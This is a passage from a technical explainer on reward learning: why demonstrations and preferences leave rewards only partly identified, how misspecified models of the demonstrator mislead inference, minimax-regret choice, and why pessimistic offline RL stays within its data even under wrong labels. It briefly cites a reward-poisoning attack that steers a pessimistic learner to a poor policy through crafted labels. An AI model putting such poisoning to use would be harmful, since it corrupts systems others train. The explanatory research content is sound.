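The condition can fail even when the data seem ample. Suppose a dispatcher ranks three outcomes without error, with a dry underpass best, the bridge second and a flooded underpass worst. This ranking doesn't determine which route is better when flooding is uncertain, because rewards of 1, 0.5 and −1 fit it and so do rewards of 1, −0.5 and −1. If the underpass floods half the time, its average reward is 0 under either set, so the bridge is the better choice under the first set and the worse choice under the second.

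A dispatcher who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who ranks outcomes perfectly. In a common model of human comparisons, the probability of preferring one outcome to another depends on the difference in reward. With the usual formula, the dispatcher would pick the dry underpass over the bridge 62 percent of the time if the difference is 0.5 and 82 percent of the time if it is 1.5. We can therefore infer the size of the difference from the error rate, but not from a perfect ranking. Skalse and colleagues caution that this requires unlimited data and mistakes that follow the assumed formula exactly, and real people's mistakes probably don't.

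Similarly, if a courier always takes the best route, we can't tell from the demonstrations whether the other routes are nearly as good or terrible. We can infer how all the routes compare if the courier takes better routes more often but sometimes takes worse ones. Skalse and colleagues show that most common data sources, including both kinds of demonstrations, are sufficient if the goal is only to find an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data, with the notable exception of rankings without mistakes.

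### Potential shaping

One way to change a reward without changing the best policy is *potential shaping*. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and define a new reward

$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Moving to a state with a higher potential brings a bonus, but the next step takes the bonus back. Adding up a whole trip with discounting, every potential cancels except the one at the start, so the return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the courier does. All policies gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

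For example, the two sets of firm costs that the economist could not tell apart differ by potential shaping. Let the potential be 4.5 for a firm that is already in the market and 0 for a firm outside it, with a discount factor of 0.9. Shaping then subtracts 4.5 from the payoff for leaving and 0.45 from the payoff for staying, and adds 4.05 to the payoff for entering. These changes turn the true costs into the costs with no scrap value.

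The cancellation requires the discount factor in the formula to be the one that the policy uses. If the reward is later used with a different factor $\gamma'$, the return contains an extra term,

$$(\gamma-\gamma')\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma'^{\,t}\,\Phi(s_{t+1}),$$

which favors policies that visit states with high potential, or low potential if $\gamma'$ is the larger factor. Since nothing limits the size of $\Phi$, even a tiny change in the discount factor can reverse the ranking of two policies.

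### When the environment changes

A change in the environment's dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to new states, causes trouble for a different reason. Suppose the underpass floods on 10 percent of days and the bridge is always worth 0.5. Here are two rewards for the underpass:

| | Dry | Flooded | Average at 10% flooding | Average at 11% flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
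| True reward | 1 | −1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Alternative | 11 | −91 | 0.80 | −0.22 |

At 10 percent flooding, both rewards make the underpass worth 0.80, so couriers with either reward would behave identically. At 11 percent, the underpass is still better under the true reward, but the bridge is better under the alternative. Skalse and colleagues call the change from one reward to the other *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward among an action's possible next states while keeping the average the same.

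They prove that wherever two environments differ in their dynamics, redistribution can make the average reward in the new environment equal any function without affecting the averages in the old one. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) go further with a measure of distance between rewards, which is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and at most 1. If a data source can't detect redistribution, every group of rewards it leaves indistinguishable contains rewards at distance 1 from each other in the new environment, however small the change in dynamics.

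How much this matters in practice depends on how extreme the alternative rewards are. At 10 percent flooding, the underpass leads the bridge by 0.3. One more percentage point of flooding can reverse that lead only if the values of the dry and flooded outcomes differ by more than 30. In the alternative reward, they differ by 102. If someone has good reason to rule out differences above 30, the extra point can't reverse the ranking, but the theorem itself sets no limit on the difference.

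Combining data sources can also exclude rewards that either source alone would allow. For example, the expected return after each action changes under potential shaping but not under redistribution, while the exact return of each complete trip changes under redistribution but not under some kinds of shaping. Observing couriers under several rates of flooding would also narrow the set, because rewards that lead to the same behavior at one rate can lead to different behavior at another, as the two rewards in the table do at 11 percent.

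### A wrong model of the demonstrator

So far, the learner has known how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. The usual models assume either that the demonstrator always acts optimally or that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. In the second model, called *Boltzmann rationality*, a parameter sets how strongly the demonstrator favors better actions. Skalse and Abate ask what happens when the learner assumes one model $f$ but the demonstrator follows another, $g$. The learner then infers some reward $R_H$ that satisfies $f(R_H)=g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward. The error is harmless if every such $R_H$ ranks policies as $R^*$ does or, by a weaker standard, has the same optimal policies as $R^*$.

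A learner that assumes the demonstrator is perfectly optimal can tolerate no error in its model of the demonstrator, whether the goal is to recover the optimal policies or the full ranking of policies. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can tolerate some error. It still recovers the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes, whatever the exact percentages. To recover the full ranking, it can be wrong only about the strength parameter. For example, a learner that sees 73 percent of couriers take the underpass might infer a difference in value of 1 when the correct parameter would give 0.5, but this only rescales the reward and doesn't change the ranking.

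A learner can misread systematic mistakes as preferences. If couriers overestimate the traffic on the bridge and usually take the underpass when the bridge would be quicker, the learner infers that they prefer the underpass.

The learner also has to assume a discount factor and a model of the environment. Suppose a courier can take a 10-minute break now or a 12-minute break at the next stop, values each break at its length in minutes, and discounts by 0.8 per stop. The later break is worth 9.6, less than 10, so the courier takes the break now. A learner who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 would calculate 11.4 for the later break, more than 10, and so has to conclude that the courier values the longer break at less than its length.

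Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee a good result if the discount factor or the dynamics are even slightly wrong. However small the error, the learned reward may differ from the true one by about 0.5 or more on the scale from 0 to 1. They note that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. The estimates for Iowa farmers lay entirely below the range that most studies assume, which suggests that the errors are not always slight.

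A related theorem shows that small errors in the observed action frequencies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. This result is less alarming because its proof uses demonstrators who are almost indifferent. If a courier takes the underpass 50.1 percent of the time, a slight miscount is enough to reverse the inferred preference, but a courier who splits trips that evenly hardly cares which route to take.

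Skalse and Abate argue that restricting only the true reward, or only the rewards that the learner considers, would do little to rescue the method. Restricting both can help. If reward depends only on the state and the action, and not on what happens next, redistribution becomes impossible. But this doesn't solve the whole problem in the example of the firm that a regulator expels from the market. Shaping had built the value of being in the market next period into the payoff for staying, and that part of the payoff remains even when the regulator expels the firm. Shaping is safe under new dynamics only if the bonus depends on the state that the firm actually reaches.

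### Choosing for the worst reward

The tolerance condition is all or nothing. One reward that gives a different answer is enough to violate it, even if acting on the wrong answer would cost almost nothing. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the cost instead. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the feasible reward set and $L(r,x)$ the loss from choosing $x$ when the true reward is $r$. They recommend the choice whose largest loss over the set is smallest, and they report that loss:

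$$x^*\in\arg\min_x\max_{r\in\mathcal{F}}L(r,x),\qquad I=\min_x\max_{r\in\mathcal{F}}L(r,x).$$

They call $I$ the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. When the loss is regret, the shortfall from the best available choice, this is the minimax-regret rule that Manski recommends to the hospital.

Suppose one must choose among outcomes $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, knowing only that $a$ is at least as good as $b$. Each choice could turn out as badly as possible:

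| Choice | Worst case | Worst regret | Worst regret if $c$ is at most 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $a$ is worth 0 and $c$ is worth as much as it can be | 1 | 0.3 |
| $b$ | $b$ is worth 0 and $a$ is worth 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $c$ | $c$ is worth 0 and $a$ is worth 1 | 1 | 1 |

Knowing that $c$ is worth at most 0.3 makes $a$ the best choice, with a worst regret of 0.3. The three rewards are still unknown, and $c$ may be better than $a$, but the possible loss is now much smaller.

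The information helps because of which rewards it rules out. It eliminates 70 percent of the feasible set by volume. Learning that $b$ is worth at most 0.1 would eliminate 81 percent, but the worst regret would stay at 1, since $a$ could still be worth 0 and $c$ worth 1. A researcher who wants to make a good choice should therefore look for data that separate the leading options, even if other data would rule out more rewards.

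The table assumes that one action is chosen with certainty. Flipping a coin between $a$ and $c$ limits the expected regret to 0.5 before the news about $c$. Afterwards, choosing $a$ with probability 10/13 and $c$ otherwise limits the expected regret to about 0.23. But randomizing with the wrong probabilities can increase the worst-case regret. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with two possible rewards for three actions, $(1,0,0)$ and $(1-\Delta,1,0)$. Always taking the first action loses at most $\Delta$. Mixing the first two actions equally loses one half under the first reward, although they suggest it would be better. The best mixture takes the second action with probability $\Delta/(1+\Delta)$, which is about 9 percent when $\Delta$ is 0.1.

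In a simulation, Lazzati and Metelli estimate how strongly an imaginary person called Alice prefers a policy that always steers right along a road to one that always steers left. The road has balls, squares and triangles on it, and Alice gives each kind of object an unknown value. Her true preference for steering right is 0.39, but the values that fit six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, imply a preference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Their method reports the midpoint, 0.20, with a maximum error of 0.82. An algorithm that picked any reward fitting the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The feedback is consistent with Alice preferring either policy, but an algorithm that returned a single fitted reward wouldn't show this.

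### How missing coverage enlarges the set

When the log has labels, each missing state-action pair adds a reward that can vary freely. The effect on a policy depends on how much of its time the policy spends there. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $u$ be the share of $d^\pi$ that falls outside the support, and let $K$ be the contribution from the labeled pairs. Then the policy's average reward satisfies

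$$K\;\le\;(1-\gamma)J(\pi)\;\le\;K+u .$$

With $K=0.56$ and $u=0.20$, the average lies between 0.56 and 0.76. These are Manski's bounds for the heating survey, with unlabeled actions replacing the tenants who did not answer. Pessimistic algorithms in effect score a policy near the lower bound.

The calculation assumes that we know where the policy goes. An offline log doesn't show where an untried turn leads, so once a policy leaves the log, all its later steps may be uncovered too. With a discount factor of 0.9, a courier who follows logged streets for ten turns and then never returns to them has $u=0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent. A single unlogged turn can therefore add much more uncertainty than its own share of the trip.

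Demonstrations without labels leave even more rewards open. A courier who sometimes tries every action will eventually visit every reachable place. An optimal courier has no reason to visit them all, and Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in the unvisited places are then almost unconstrained. They only have to be low enough that going there would not be better than what the courier did.

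For example, suppose an optimal courier always takes the bridge, and the rest of that trip is worth 5. The streets beyond the underpass could be worth 100 as long as the reward for riding through it is −85 or lower, because $-85+0.9\times100=5$. They could also be worth −100. Both values fit the courier's choice equally well. If a road closure forced the courier to start on the far side of the underpass, a courier maximizing the first reward would stay in those streets, while one maximizing the second would leave at once.

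In a purely offline setting, the learner doesn't know the dynamics either. Whether the bridge is optimal depends partly on where the riverside path goes, and no logged trip shows this. The learner could keep every reward that makes the bridge best for at least one possible destination of the path. This larger set is sure to include the true reward. Or it could keep only the rewards that make the bridge best for every possible destination, a smaller set that may exclude the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli mention several studies that estimate the feasible set from fixed batches of demonstrations. The guarantees in those studies assume *concentrability*, a form of coverage that limits how much more often a relevant policy visits a situation than it appears in the data.

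### Which rewards are plausible?

Worst-case reasoning gives a far-fetched reward the same influence as a likely one. In the example with three outcomes, it treats $a$, $b$ and $c$ as equally risky until we get the information about $c$. Many people would find that too cautious, because knowing that $a$ is at least as good as $b$ seems like a reason to pick $a$.

The Bayesian alternative leads to the same conclusion. It starts with a probability distribution over rewards, called a prior, then updates it on the data and minimizes the expected loss. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir applied this approach to inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. If all rewards between 0 and 1 are equally likely before we learn that $a$ is at least as good as $b$, the expected values afterwards are 2/3 for $a$, 1/3 for $b$ and 1/2 for $c$. Choosing $a$ has an expected regret of 1/12, compared with 1/4 for $c$.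 Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume that no prior is available.

The source of the prior matters more here than in most statistics, because the data can't correct all of the prior. Two rewards that predict exactly the same data have the same likelihood, so the prior alone sets their relative odds, and updating never changes them. If the prior makes the first three times as likely as the second, it will still be three times as likely after a million observations.

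The obvious prior is one that favors simplicity. Manski objected that nobody had shown simpler hypotheses to be more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a different problem, which is that the simplest explanations of someone's behavior include absurd ones. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that turns rewards into policies and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who sees the policy $\pi$ has to find a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

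If the planner can be anything, so can the reward. Take a courier who crosses the bridge every day. The courier may like the bridge and choose what seems best at each step. The courier may hate the bridge and choose what seems worst. Or the courier may want nothing and cross out of habit. In general, the following pairs fit any policy:

- a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero everywhere
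- a planner that maximizes immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimizes immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, since applying the planner to the reward gives $\pi$. A few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into any of the three pairs above, so each is at most a small constant longer than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the sign of the reward in the sensible pair, and having the planner reverse it back, gives another pair of nearly the same length that produces the same behavior but implies the opposite preferences.

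The proof depends on the programming language, because a contrived language could make any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann make the mild assumption that the language can briefly express operations such as "flip the sign" or "take the maximum". Their claim that sensible explanations are substantially *more* complex than absurd ones is a conjecture. They argue that a sensible explanation must specify exactly how biased a person is in each situation, and that judgments about what counts as a bias vary between cultures and even within one person. Even without the conjecture, a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its negative.

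Observing more behavior doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. It helps to know the planner. For example, engineers who wrote a routing program to search for the route with the highest score can rule out that it is searching for the lowest. Engineers know less about a trained neural network like the one that controls the hopping robot. They chose its training algorithm, but they can't tell from that whether the network plans at all, or toward what.

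People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes routinely, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Most people would assume, for instance, that a courier who curses on reaching the bridge had meant to go another way. A log of the courier's turns, however long, can't provide that assumption.

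## Why pessimistic learners stay inside their data

An offline learning algorithm must assume some value for actions that its log doesn't record. Pessimistic algorithms assume a low one. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm learns a policy that stays within its data in the long run, even when the labels favor leaving. Whether that policy is good depends on what the data contain.

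### Assuming the worst

Suppose couriers can cross the old town through the market or along the canal. The log has 1,000 trips through the market with an average reward of 0.60, and two trips along the canal with an average of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that picks the highest average sends everyone along the canal, based on only two trips. A pessimistic program compares lower confidence limits. A standard 95 percent margin is about 0.04 for 1,000 trips and 0.96 for two, so the lower limit is 0.56 for the market and 0, the bottom of the scale, for the canal, and the program picks the market.

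Jiang and Xie show what this rule guarantees. Let $R(a)$ be the true average reward of route $a$, $R^-(a)$ its lower limit, and $\hat a$ the route with the highest lower limit. If the limits are valid, then for every route $a$

$$R(a)-R(\hat a)\;\le\;R(a)-R^-(a),$$

because $R(\hat a)\ge R^-(\hat a)\ge R^-(a)$. Compared with any route, the program loses at most the amount by which it underestimates that route. It will do about as well as every well-recorded route, but it may do much worse than the canal.

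Pessimism takes several forms when a learner makes a sequence of decisions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *pessimistic value iteration*, an algorithm by Jin, Yang and Wang that subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each state-action pair. The penalty grows with the estimate's uncertainty. Other algorithms ignore rare actions, or score each policy by the least favorable estimate that fits the data. Another algorithm, MOReL, fits several models of the environment to the log. Where their predictions differ too much, it treats the action as leading to an imaginary state with a large negative reward on every later step.

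### Reversed labels in a three-state world

A small example shows how such a penalty can outweigh the labels. A robot can be standing straight (state A), leaning (B) or fallen over (X). It starts in A, where it can stay or move to B. From B it can return to A or move to X, where recording stops. The true reward is 1 per step in A or B and 0 in X, and the discount factor is 0.9. The log contains all four moves but no action taken in X.

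Now reverse the labels, so that every step in A or B has a label of −1. The algorithm has no data about X and assumes that it pays $-\lambda$ per step. Staying in A and B forever is worth

$$-1-0.9-0.81-\dots=-10,$$

and leaving as fast as possible is worth

$$-1-0.9-\lambda\,(0.81+0.729+\dots)=-1.9-8.1\lambda .$$

The two are equal when $\lambda=1$, so the agent stays exactly when $\lambda$ exceeds 1. Its true return is then 10, the highest possible. Every step in A or B is labeled as a loss, but the agent can avoid that loss only by entering a state to which the algorithm assigns a lower value.

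The penalty has to be large relative to the labels. With labels of −100, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 100. If an algorithm applied the penalty only once, on entering X, that penalty would have to outweigh all the later losses that leaving avoids. It would therefore have to exceed 10, or 100 if the discount factor were 0.99.

Behavior cloning doesn't have this property. Suppose the agent in the log drifts from A half the time and pushes from B a fifth of the time. The values of A and B for a policy that copies these frequencies satisfy

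$$V_A=1+0.9\,(0.5V_A+0.5V_B),\qquad V_B=1+0.9\,(0.8V_A),$$

which gives $V_A\approx6.4$. Every action the clone takes in A or B is in the log, yet the clone eventually ends up in X. Staying inside the data requires looking ahead, because a recorded action can lead to a state with no recorded continuation.

Li and colleagues demonstrate the difference in a small grid world, where an agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. In their log of 500 episodes, the agent takes the best route to the key in 100 and touches the lava in the other 400. Cloning imitates the majority, so it touches the lava and earns −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration reaches the key and earns 0.92, the best possible return, whether the labels are correct, zero, random or reversed. To make the successful episodes longer, the researchers ended an episode whenever the agent touched lava. An agent that reaches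 the key can stay there, so only the successful episodes last all 20 steps.

"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" calls the tendency to stay in the data a *survival instinct*. The name is a metaphor, since nothing in the algorithm represents the agent's continued existence. The robot stays upright because recording stopped when it fell. If recording had stopped whenever the robot stood up, the same calculation would keep it on the floor.

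### The constrained problem

To state the result in general, write $J_f(\pi)$ for the discounted return of policy $\pi$ when the reward is $f$. Let $\tilde r$ be the labels, right or wrong, and let $c(s,a)$ be 1 for every state-action pair outside the support and 0 for every pair inside it. Li and colleagues show that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le 0 .$$

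Since $c$ is never negative, the constraint forbids leaving the support at all. The constraint follows from a property that Li and colleagues call *admissibility*, rather than from a rule programmed into the algorithm.

Take every reward $\bar r$ that matches the labels on the data and has any value between $-R$ and 1 elsewhere. An algorithm is $R$-admissible if, with enough data, its policy $\hat\pi$ does nearly as well as every covered policy $\pi$ under all of these rewards:

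$$J_{\bar r}(\pi)-J_{\bar r}(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon .$$

In the three-state example with $R=2$, one of these rewards is −2 in X, which makes the return from leaving 8.1 lower than the return from staying. Staying is a covered policy, so an algorithm that left would violate the condition. Another reward in the set is 1 in X, which makes leaving much better than staying, but the condition doesn't require the algorithm to match leaving because leaving isn't a covered policy. The algorithm must therefore stay to avoid a possible loss outside the data, even if it misses a possible gain there.

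The minimax-regret rule that Manski recommends to the hospital would count both. Suppose the reward at X could be anything from −2 to 1. By the reversed labels, staying is worth −10 and leaving is worth somewhere between −18.1 and 6.2. Leaving could turn out 8.1 worse than staying, or as much as 16.2 better, so an agent that has to pick one should leave under this rule. Jiang and Xie likewise give an example in which maximizing the worst-case return and minimizing the worst-case regret lead to different choices. So caution alone doesn't keep a policy in its data, and it also matters that the algorithm doesn't count the return it might miss by staying there.

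The proof picks out one reward from the set, $\tilde r-\lambda c$, which equals the labels on the data and is lower by $\lambda$ everywhere else. Let $\pi^\dagger$ be the best policy, by the labels, among those that never leave the data. Its penalty is zero, so admissibility gives

$$J_{\tilde r}(\pi^\dagger)-J_{\tilde r}(\hat\pi)+\lambda J_c(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon .$$

The penalty term is never negative, so the learned policy is within $\varepsilon$ of $\pi^\dagger$ by the labels. To bound the time it spends outside the data, note that labels between −1 and 1 let $\hat\pi$ beat $\pi^\dagger$ by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

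$$J_c(\hat\pi)\le\frac{\varepsilon+2/(1-\gamma)}{\lambda}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\lambda=1000$, the policy spends at most about $0.02 + \varepsilon/1000$ discounted steps outside the data.

Li and colleagues get a tighter bound than this simplified version by using the *sensitivity*, $\kappa(\delta)$, which is how much label return a policy could gain if it were allowed $\delta$ discounted steps outside the data. In the example, reversing the true reward of 0 in X leaves it at 0, so each discounted step in X avoids a loss of 1 and $\kappa(\delta)=\delta$. A modest penalty is enough to offset a gain this small. With $\lambda=2$, a policy that spends $k$ discounted steps in X scores $-(10-k)-2k=-10-k$, compared with $-10$ for staying inside the data. If the algorithm guarantees a regret of at most 0.1, its policy can spend at most 0.1 discounted steps in X.

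In *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, a plain-language summary of the same work, Li, Misra and colleagues count nine algorithms that provably have this property given suitable data. The proofs cover problems with a finite number of states and actions, and for some of the algorithms the researchers analyze a slightly modified version. For example, their version of MOReL also has to learn the reward, which the original took as known. The nine don't include implicit Q-learning or conservative Q-learning, two popular algorithms that the researchers tested.

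### When staying inside is enough

A policy that never leaves its data can still be bad. Li and colleagues therefore need a second condition, *positive data bias*, which connects staying in the data to doing well by the true reward $r$. Let $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ be a class of possible labelings, which need not include the true reward, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that is optimal for $r$. Let $\Pi(\tilde r,\delta)$ contain every policy that comes within $\delta$ of the best label return in the constrained problem and spends at most $\delta$ discounted steps outside the data. The data are $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for the class if, for every $\delta\ge0$,

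$$\max_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal R}}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi(\tilde r,\delta)}\;\big[J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi)\big]\;\le\;\epsilon+O(\delta).$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ means a stronger bias, and $\epsilon=0$ means an infinite one. The double maximum makes the condition demanding, because one bad labeling, or one bad policy that ties for best, is enough to violate it.

The three-state data meet the condition with $\epsilon=0$ under any labeling, because every policy that stays in A and B has a true return of 10.

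Li and colleagues describe several ways in which data acquire such a bias:

- If an optimal policy generated all the data, following it is the only way to stay inside them, so the bias is infinite for every labeling. A deterministic policy that is nearly optimal gives a large but finite bias.
- If people stop recording when an attempt goes badly, the longer runs tend to be the better ones. Li and colleagues call this a *length bias*. It can arise even when the policy that produced the data is poor, as in the grid world, where four in five episodes ended in lava.
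- If the labels differ from the true reward only by potential shaping, they rank policies correctly, and any data that cover an optimal policy will do.

Engineers often create a length bias without meaning to. Their time is limited, so they reset a robot that is making no progress. They also intervene before it breaks something.

### A fourth state gives the labels their influence back

We can add to the example a recorded state C, which the agent can reach from A and where it can lie still for a true reward of 0 per step. An agent that moves to C immediately gets a true return of 1 from its single step in A, so policies that stay in the data now have true returns from 1 to 10. The table shows how a pessimistic algorithm with $\lambda=2$ scores three policies under different labels.

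| Policy | True return | Score with correct labels | Score with zero labels | Score with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A and B | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Push into X as soon as possible | 1.9 | −14.3 | −16.2 | −18.1 |
| Move to C and lie still | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Without the last row, staying in A and B has the highest score in every column. With that row included, the agent stays upright if the labels are correct and lies down if they are reversed. If the labels are all zero, the scores tie, and the algorithm's inductive bias determines what the agent does. The agent still avoids X in all three columns, so pessimism works as before. But the data no longer have a positive bias, and $\epsilon$ rises from 0 to 9 for any class that includes the zero or the reversed labels.

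Even small labels can change what the agent does. A label of 0.01 in A and B and 0 in C keeps the agent upright, and changing the 0.01 to −0.01 makes it lie down. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that labels can lead a pessimistic learner to a poor policy when the data cover that policy and the labels rank it clearly above all the good ones.

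So the right kind of narrow data makes labels unnecessary, but labels matter again when the data are broader. This conflicts with the usual advice to collect data that are as varied as possible. That advice makes sense when the labels are good, because wider coverage can add better policies for the algorithm to find. The exploratory data that helped the simulated walker of Yarats and colleagues came with correct rewards. In the example, C is no better than what the log already contained, and including it means that wrong labels can make the learned policy worse.

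Researchers can't test how well a program infers rewards on a dataset where any reward labels work, because good and bad inferences would lead to similar performance. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first trains on zero, random and reversed rewards to make sure that wrong labels hurt performance on the datasets it uses.

Cloning can do better than pessimism on such data. Suppose the logged agent stays in A but moves to C once in a thousand steps and then never leaves. A clone copies how often the agent acts this way, so it moves to C just as rarely and earns about 9.9. A pessimistic algorithm with reversed labels and plenty of data maximizes those labels, so it moves to C immediately and earns 1.

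With a finite log, the rarity of a behavior does make a pessimistic agent somewhat less likely to choose it. Pessimistic value iteration subtracts $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ from the value of a pair that occurs $n$ times, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose staying in A occurs 10,000 times in the log, while moving to C and lying there occur four times each. Under reversed labels with $\beta=1$, staying has a value of −10.1 and lying down −6, so the agent lies down. With $\beta=3$, staying has a value of −10.3 and lying down −16, so the agent stays upright, much as it would if C were missing from the log. Whether a behavior counts as covered therefore depends partly on the algorithm's settings.

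### The main theorem and its two corollaries

The theorem combines both conditions. If the data are $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for a class of labelings and the algorithm is pessimistic enough, then for any labels in that class the learned policy satisfies, with high probability,

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\le\epsilon+O(\iota)$$

and

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\Pr\big(\hat\pi\text{ has left the support by step }t\big)\le\iota .$$

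The error $\iota$ is $\delta+\kappa(\delta)$ plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. Making $\delta$ smaller requires more pessimism. The first inequality bounds the policy's loss under the true reward, and the second bounds how likely the policy is to stray outside the data.

It follows that offline learning is *doubly robust*, meaning that it can find a nearly optimal policy if either the labels are correct or the data are positively biased. Li and colleagues borrow the term from statistical estimators that work if either of two models is right. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) provides some evidence from medicine. A controller trained on patients' preferences got significantly worse only when all of the preference labels were wrong, and the researchers name pessimism as a possible reason.

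The other corollary is that if the data contain only safe states, and some policy can stay among them, the learned policy will visit only safe states with high probability, whatever the labels are. This holds even if the policy that produced the data is unsafe. The hopping robot, for example, does fall, but each recording ends just before it does, so the data contain no falls.

The result therefore depends on whether the log flags the last step of a run. Many logs do, and algorithms usually treat everything after the flag as worth zero. The flag in effect adds X to the data as a recorded state with a reward of 0. Under reversed labels, leaving would then be worth −1.9 and staying −10, so the agent would fall as fast as it could. Before training on wrong labels, Li and colleagues removed the steps on which a robot falls. For tasks with a goal, they instead flagged the successful endings, which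 adds a state where the agent can remain at the goal forever.

### How much do the premises assume?

Li and colleagues assume that the data cover an optimal policy. This is less restrictive than it looks, because an algorithm can still compete with the best covered policy when the data leave out the optimal one. Jiang and Xie prove such a guarantee for correct labels. If the riverside path is the best route and nobody recorded it, the program can do no better than the underpass, and the difference between the two routes becomes part of $\epsilon$.

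The theorem also requires that some policy can stay in the data indefinitely. If every action in A or B carried a 5 percent risk of slipping into X, no policy could satisfy the constraint. A large penalty would still favor policies that slip later, but the theorem would no longer apply. The theorem also assumes that $\kappa(\delta)$ shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does, so that a tiny violation can't bring a large gain. This can fail in a task that goes on forever, but it always holds in a task with a fixed number of steps $H$, because $\kappa(\delta)$ is at most $(2H+1)\delta$.

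The safety guarantee is weaker for long tasks because discounting gives late events less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that is certain to leave the data at step 30 adds only $0.9^{30}$, or about 0.04, to the sum in the theorem. So $\iota$ can be small even if the robot falls every time, as long as it falls late enough. For tasks with a fixed length, the theorem instead bounds the probability of leaving the data at any point in the episode, which is closer to what most people mean by safe.

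Making a learner pessimistic enough is harder than the three-state example suggests. A larger assumed penalty also weakens the guarantee on regret. In the bound for MOReL, regret grows in proportion to the penalty and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of recorded steps, so a penalty ten times as large requires 10,000 times as much data to keep the same guarantee. Li and colleagues say that their bounds aren't tight, so actual requirements may be much lower. The right amount of pessimism isn't obvious in practice either. In their main experiments, they tried up to four settings for each dataset and type of label and kept the one that scored best by the true reward, which someone with only wrong labels could not do. The theory also leaves out the difficulty of finding a policy that stays in the data, which may be considerable for a neural network controlling a robot.

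The argument relies most on the premise of positive data bias, which nobody can verify from the log alone because it depends on the true reward. Recordings of a robot standing and leaning have an infinite positive bias if the designers want it upright, but they are useless if the designers want it to lie down when people come near. Nobody could tell these cases apart using statistics computed from the states and actions. As with the assumption about the missing tenants, support for the premise has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how people collected the data.

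### When the covered behavior is bad

The pessimism that preserves good behavior despite wrong labels can also keep a robot behaving badly when the labels are correct. Suppose a technician stops recording whenever the robot begins to get up, so the log contains only lying still. A robot that starts on the floor could earn a true return of 9 by getting up and then staying in A (0 for the first step plus $0.9\times10$). But the algorithm has no data on what happens after the robot gets up, so it assigns a reward of $-\lambda$ to each later step. With correct labels, lying still is worth 0 and getting up is worth $-9\lambda$, so the robot stays on the floor for any positive $\lambda$. Changing the labels makes no difference because the log contains only one behavior.

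Li and colleagues mention gender and racial biases in data as cases where this matters, because relabeling won't easily correct them. The remedy is to add examples of the desired behavior, with labels good enough to make the algorithm favor them. Once the data includes these examples, the quality of the labels matters again.

If staying inside the data is enough, a program could learn to avoid harm without seeing examples of it. A hospital could train one on acceptable treatments without first recording what happens to patients who get dangerous ones. This works only if the log contains no other treatments and the program is pessimistic enough about treatments outside the log.

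### Why online learners lack this property

Online algorithms usually treat uncertainty in the opposite way. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard strategy as optimism, in which the algorithm inflates its estimates for uncertain actions so that the agent tries them and collects the missing information.

In the three-state example, an optimistic algorithm starts by assuming that X gives the maximum reward of 1 per step. Under reversed labels, the agent therefore estimates the return from leaving as $-1.9+8.1=6.2$ and enters X. It then learns that X gives a reward of 0, so leaving actually returns −1.9. This is still better than the −10 for staying, so the agent keeps leaving on every later attempt, and its true return is 1.9. With correct labels, the same optimism does little harm, because the agent learns that X gives no reward and goes back to staying in A and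 B.

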